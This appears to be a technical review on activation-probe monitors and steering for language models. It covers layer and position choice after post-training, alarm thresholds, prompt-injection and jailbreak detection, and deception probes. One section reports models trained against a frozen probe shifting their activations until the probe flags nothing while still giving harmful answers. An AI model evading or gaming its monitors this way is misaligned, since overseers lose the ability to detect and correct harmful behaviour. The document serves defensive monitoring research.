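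In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fixed layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before seeing any calibration or test results, then used it to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao later reused the same layer for browser tasks. Fixing the layer in advance stops a researcher from picking one that happens to do well on the test, but it doesn't show that layer 14 is a good choice.

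*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) describes a probe that uses one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2026) describes a probe that joins the activations from every layer into one vector to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of a set of past jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) got past the all-layer probe, and more got past every version that used fewer layers.

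| Monitor | Model | Layers | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31 of 80 | Whole conversation, with learned weights |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 of 28 | Last token before the agent acts |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One middle layer | Whole prompt |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | All | Every token, including the response as the model writes it |

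The work on the three single-layer monitors does not compare the best layer before and after post-training. McKenzie and colleagues tested smaller models, but these were not earlier versions of the same model. Anthropic's probe uses every layer, so there is no layer to choose again after post-training. It still has to fit the model it monitors, and the production version uses Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

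Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, came closer to repeating the test after post-training. They trained deception probes on Llama and Qwen models and on DeepSeek's distilled versions. Accuracy was 70% to 80% for the models above 7 billion parameters and over 90% for their reasoning counterparts. The probes classified arguments that the models themselves had written, so accuracy may have been higher for the reasoning models only because their deceptive arguments were easier to recognize.

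A developer can also run the monitor on a different model from the one being updated. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes replaying transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probing that model's layer 27. An update to Gemini would change the transcripts but not GLM's layers or directions. This method requires an extra pass through the second model, and the monitor can detect only what shows in the text.

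### Token positions can matter more than layers

Kramár and colleagues kept the layer fixed and compared ways of combining scores across a prompt. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe they selected, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. Its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was 1.2%, compared with 0.5% for the simple average.

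The arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 describe an attack and score +10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get. The highest ten-token window scores +10. (These scores are invented, but the long harmless prompts in the study did average over 900,000 tokens.)

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token alone consistently did poorly, while probes that combined scores from the whole conversation did best. They were trying to detect a property of the conversation, and the evidence for it was spread over many tokens. Probing the last token makes more sense for predicting what the model is about to do, which was Gao's aim.

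A search after post-training should also cover several positions, because training can change when a decision forms, as it did in Mendi and Bent's models.

### A high AUC can hide a poor alarm

Even without an update, a probe with a high AUC can miss most cases at a strict threshold. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at 2% false positives and only 18.9% at 1%. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text.

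Gao's results are more extreme. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, a probe on the average activation had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts. Gao then set thresholds for whole cases, each with ten attempts at the same task. At the 5% threshold, this probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once, and the last-token probe caught two.

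Grouping the attempts matters because false alarms accumulate. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, ten of them have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting it off at least once.

How much a probe adds to a text-only monitor can also depend on the threshold. On data from McKenzie and colleagues, Gao found nearly equal AUCs, 0.940 for the text monitor and 0.945 for the probe. At thresholds meant to give 5% false positives, the text monitor caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs, the probe 50%, and the two combined 64%. Some of the probe's lead may come from a looser threshold, since its actual false-positive rate was 1.0%, versus 0.3% for the text monitor. On AgentDojo, the probe added nothing at the 5% threshold, where the text monitor also caught two cases.

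Gao's last-token threshold was set to give a 10% false-positive rate on AgentDojo, but it gave 18.7% on new tasks with the same model. If the false-positive rate rises after a model update, developers should therefore check whether the prompts changed too.

### Choosing where to steer

The best layer for a probe often doesn't predict the best layer for steering, so researchers need to search for the steering layer separately. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) also found in *Stories in Space* that steering at one layer can fail when steering at several works. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening each one was. They then steered the model towards an emotion by adding a probe's weight vector to the activations around layer 9, where their probes were close to their most accurate.

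When Bigelow and colleagues steered at one layer, probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings didn't change. Steering at about seven neighbouring layers did change the output. They conclude that later layers correct for an intervention at a single layer.

Another explanation is that a probe's weights point in a direction that has little effect on later layers. Vectors made from the difference of class means did work at a single layer, which suggests the problem lay partly in the direction. The total steering strength could also matter, since it was seven times larger if each of the seven layers received a vector of the same strength. Comparing seven vectors with one vector seven times as strong would separate the effect of total strength from that of the number of layers.

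These results suggest trying a difference-of-means vector at one layer first and moving to a range of layers only if that fails. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the difference-of-means vectors also had less effect on untargeted emotions, although their largest effect on the targeted emotion was smaller. Steering several layers can do more damage. For example, steering Qwen's refusals at five layers halved its score on general knowledge questions.

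There is little evidence on whether post-training changes which layer is best for steering. A small project posted on an online forum steered base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models towards "reasoning" and away from "memorization", and the most effective layer differed between them. The project didn't test random vectors, so the differences may be noise. The Olmo 3 results from Heidari and colleagues are somewhat better evidence that SFT can change which layers respond most. Either result is reason enough to retest a steering vector after SFT.

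### What happens when training uses the probe

Some developers may want to use a probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports what this does to the probe. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers started with two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models that would comply with harmful requests, and applied a probe at layer 19 to the responses each model wrote during training. For each token, the loss was

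max(0, 1 + z(h))

where z(h) is the probe's score and a positive score means "harmful". The loss reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

With a frozen probe, the models learned to shift their activations towards "harmless" for both harmful and harmless responses, until the probe stopped flagging anything. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. The harmful and harmless activations remained separable, so the probe still ranked harmful responses above harmless ones even though its threshold no longer worked, as in the bluffing models that Bottman and Oblomkov studied.

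Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful answers became far less common, while the probe's direction turned up to 90 degrees from where it started. A separate experiment on honesty used probes on layers 20 to 35 of Qwen3-14B. The model's honesty score on a benchmark of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

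As a side effect of the harmfulness training, the models rarely refused outright and often produced broken text or reinterpreted the request. One model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked how to make a bomb.

Training at layer 19 did not remove information about harmfulness from that layer or the rest of the network. The researchers fitted new probes at every layer throughout training and could still read harmfulness from most layers. After training with updated probes, the best new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. When the researchers replaced the probe with a newly trained one after every step, harmfulness became harder to read from some later layers.

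This is encouraging for later audits, but the main test used stored responses from a labelled dataset. It shows that a trained model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, not that a probe would detect it if the model learned a new way to hide its own behaviour. A developer who trains against a probe should keep a separate set of labelled examples for auditing and never use it to update the training probe. The developer also needs to refit the audit probe at every layer after training.

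### A procedure for a newly post-trained model

The following procedure uses 1,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and a 32-layer model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

1. Divide the prompts into 600 for training probes, 200 for choosing between them and 200 for the final test. Keep variants of the same prompt in the same group, and include both classes in every format the model will encounter.
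2. Train a text-only classifier on the same 600 prompts.
3. Run the model on every prompt and save the activations from all 32 layers. Save both the last token and the average over the prompt. Then let the model respond, and save the activations at several points in its reasoning and just before it acts.
4. Fit a probe at every layer and position. On the 200 selection prompts, find the band of neighbouring layers whose scores are within one standard error of the best. Keep the old layer if it falls inside the band, and otherwise choose one near the middle.
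5. Search for the steering layer separately. Build a difference-of-means vector at each candidate layer and measure its effects on both the target behaviour and unrelated tasks.
6. Set the monitor's threshold on new harmless prompts from the setting where it will run.
7. Compare the probe with the text-only classifier on the final 200 prompts, with both thresholds set for the same false-positive rate.

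The band in step 4 will often be wide, because with 100 selection prompts in each class, the standard error of an AUC near 0.95 is about 0.016. A wide band is useful because a layer is less likely to have scored well by chance if the layers on both sides of it also score well.

The number of prompts needed for step 6 depends on the false-positive rate. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples as

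m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For α and δ both at 5%, m is 59. To see why, suppose the threshold is the highest score among the 59 examples. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if all 59 scored below the point that separates off the top 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a false-positive rate of 1%, m rises to 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. Gao had only 23 suitable examples for the browser tasks and therefore set no threshold at all.

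This guarantee applies only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. Developers also have to decide which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

### What the search costs

Saving one position from every layer takes

1,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144,000 bytes

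or about 262 MB. Five positions take 1.3 GB. Saving every token of 500-token prompts would take 131 GB, which is still affordable. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

Searching the positions in the prompt takes 1,000 forward passes, one per prompt. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. For prompts of 200 tokens, that comes to 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in seconds. Searching the positions in the response takes longer because the model has to write its answers first. Labelling the prompts may well cost more than the computing.

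Steering takes more compute to test because each combination of layer and strength requires new responses. Testing 32 layers at three strengths on 100 prompts takes 9,600 responses. Testing only the top three layers in Hundia and colleagues' proposed ranking reduces this to 900. Their ranking sometimes missed the best layer, so the full search is still worthwhile for an important intervention.

Using all the layers in one probe removes the need to choose one, but the probe then has many more weights to fit. A probe on one layer of this model has 4,096 weights, and a probe on all 32 has 131,072, more than 200 for each of the 600 training prompts. The larger probe would need strong regularization or many more examples.

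### When a full search is unnecessary

Skipping layers saves little work when building a monitor, because one forward pass produces the activations for all of them. Skipping the labelling and the steering tests saves more, and is justified after some model updates. Quantization rarely damaged the probes in Duan's benchmark, and the RL-only checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had almost the same activations as their base models. A developer can check for cases like these by running the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts. If the activations and the old probe's scores barely change, the old layer should still work for monitoring, but the threshold needs to be checked.

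The full procedure is needed for a new chat format, a first round of SFT, a switch to reasoning before answering, or training aimed at the monitored behaviour. It is also needed for RL that could reward deception, even if an earlier, harmless run used the same algorithm.

A single-layer monitor is defensible if the probe performs about equally well at nearby layers, the developer has checked it on the current model, and it catches more than a text-only classifier at the threshold in use. It is easier to justify as the first stage of a larger system, where a false alarm triggers a second check instead of a refusal. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, the probe handled clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to a language model. Together they had a lower error rate than either one alone. The second stage can't catch an attack that the probe dismisses as harmless, so the threshold for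 passing cases on has to be low.

Monitoring a single layer is hardest to justify when people are actively trying to evade the monitor and it must raise very few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on jailbreaks under these conditions, with the refusal rate on ordinary conversations set at 0.1%, and probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.
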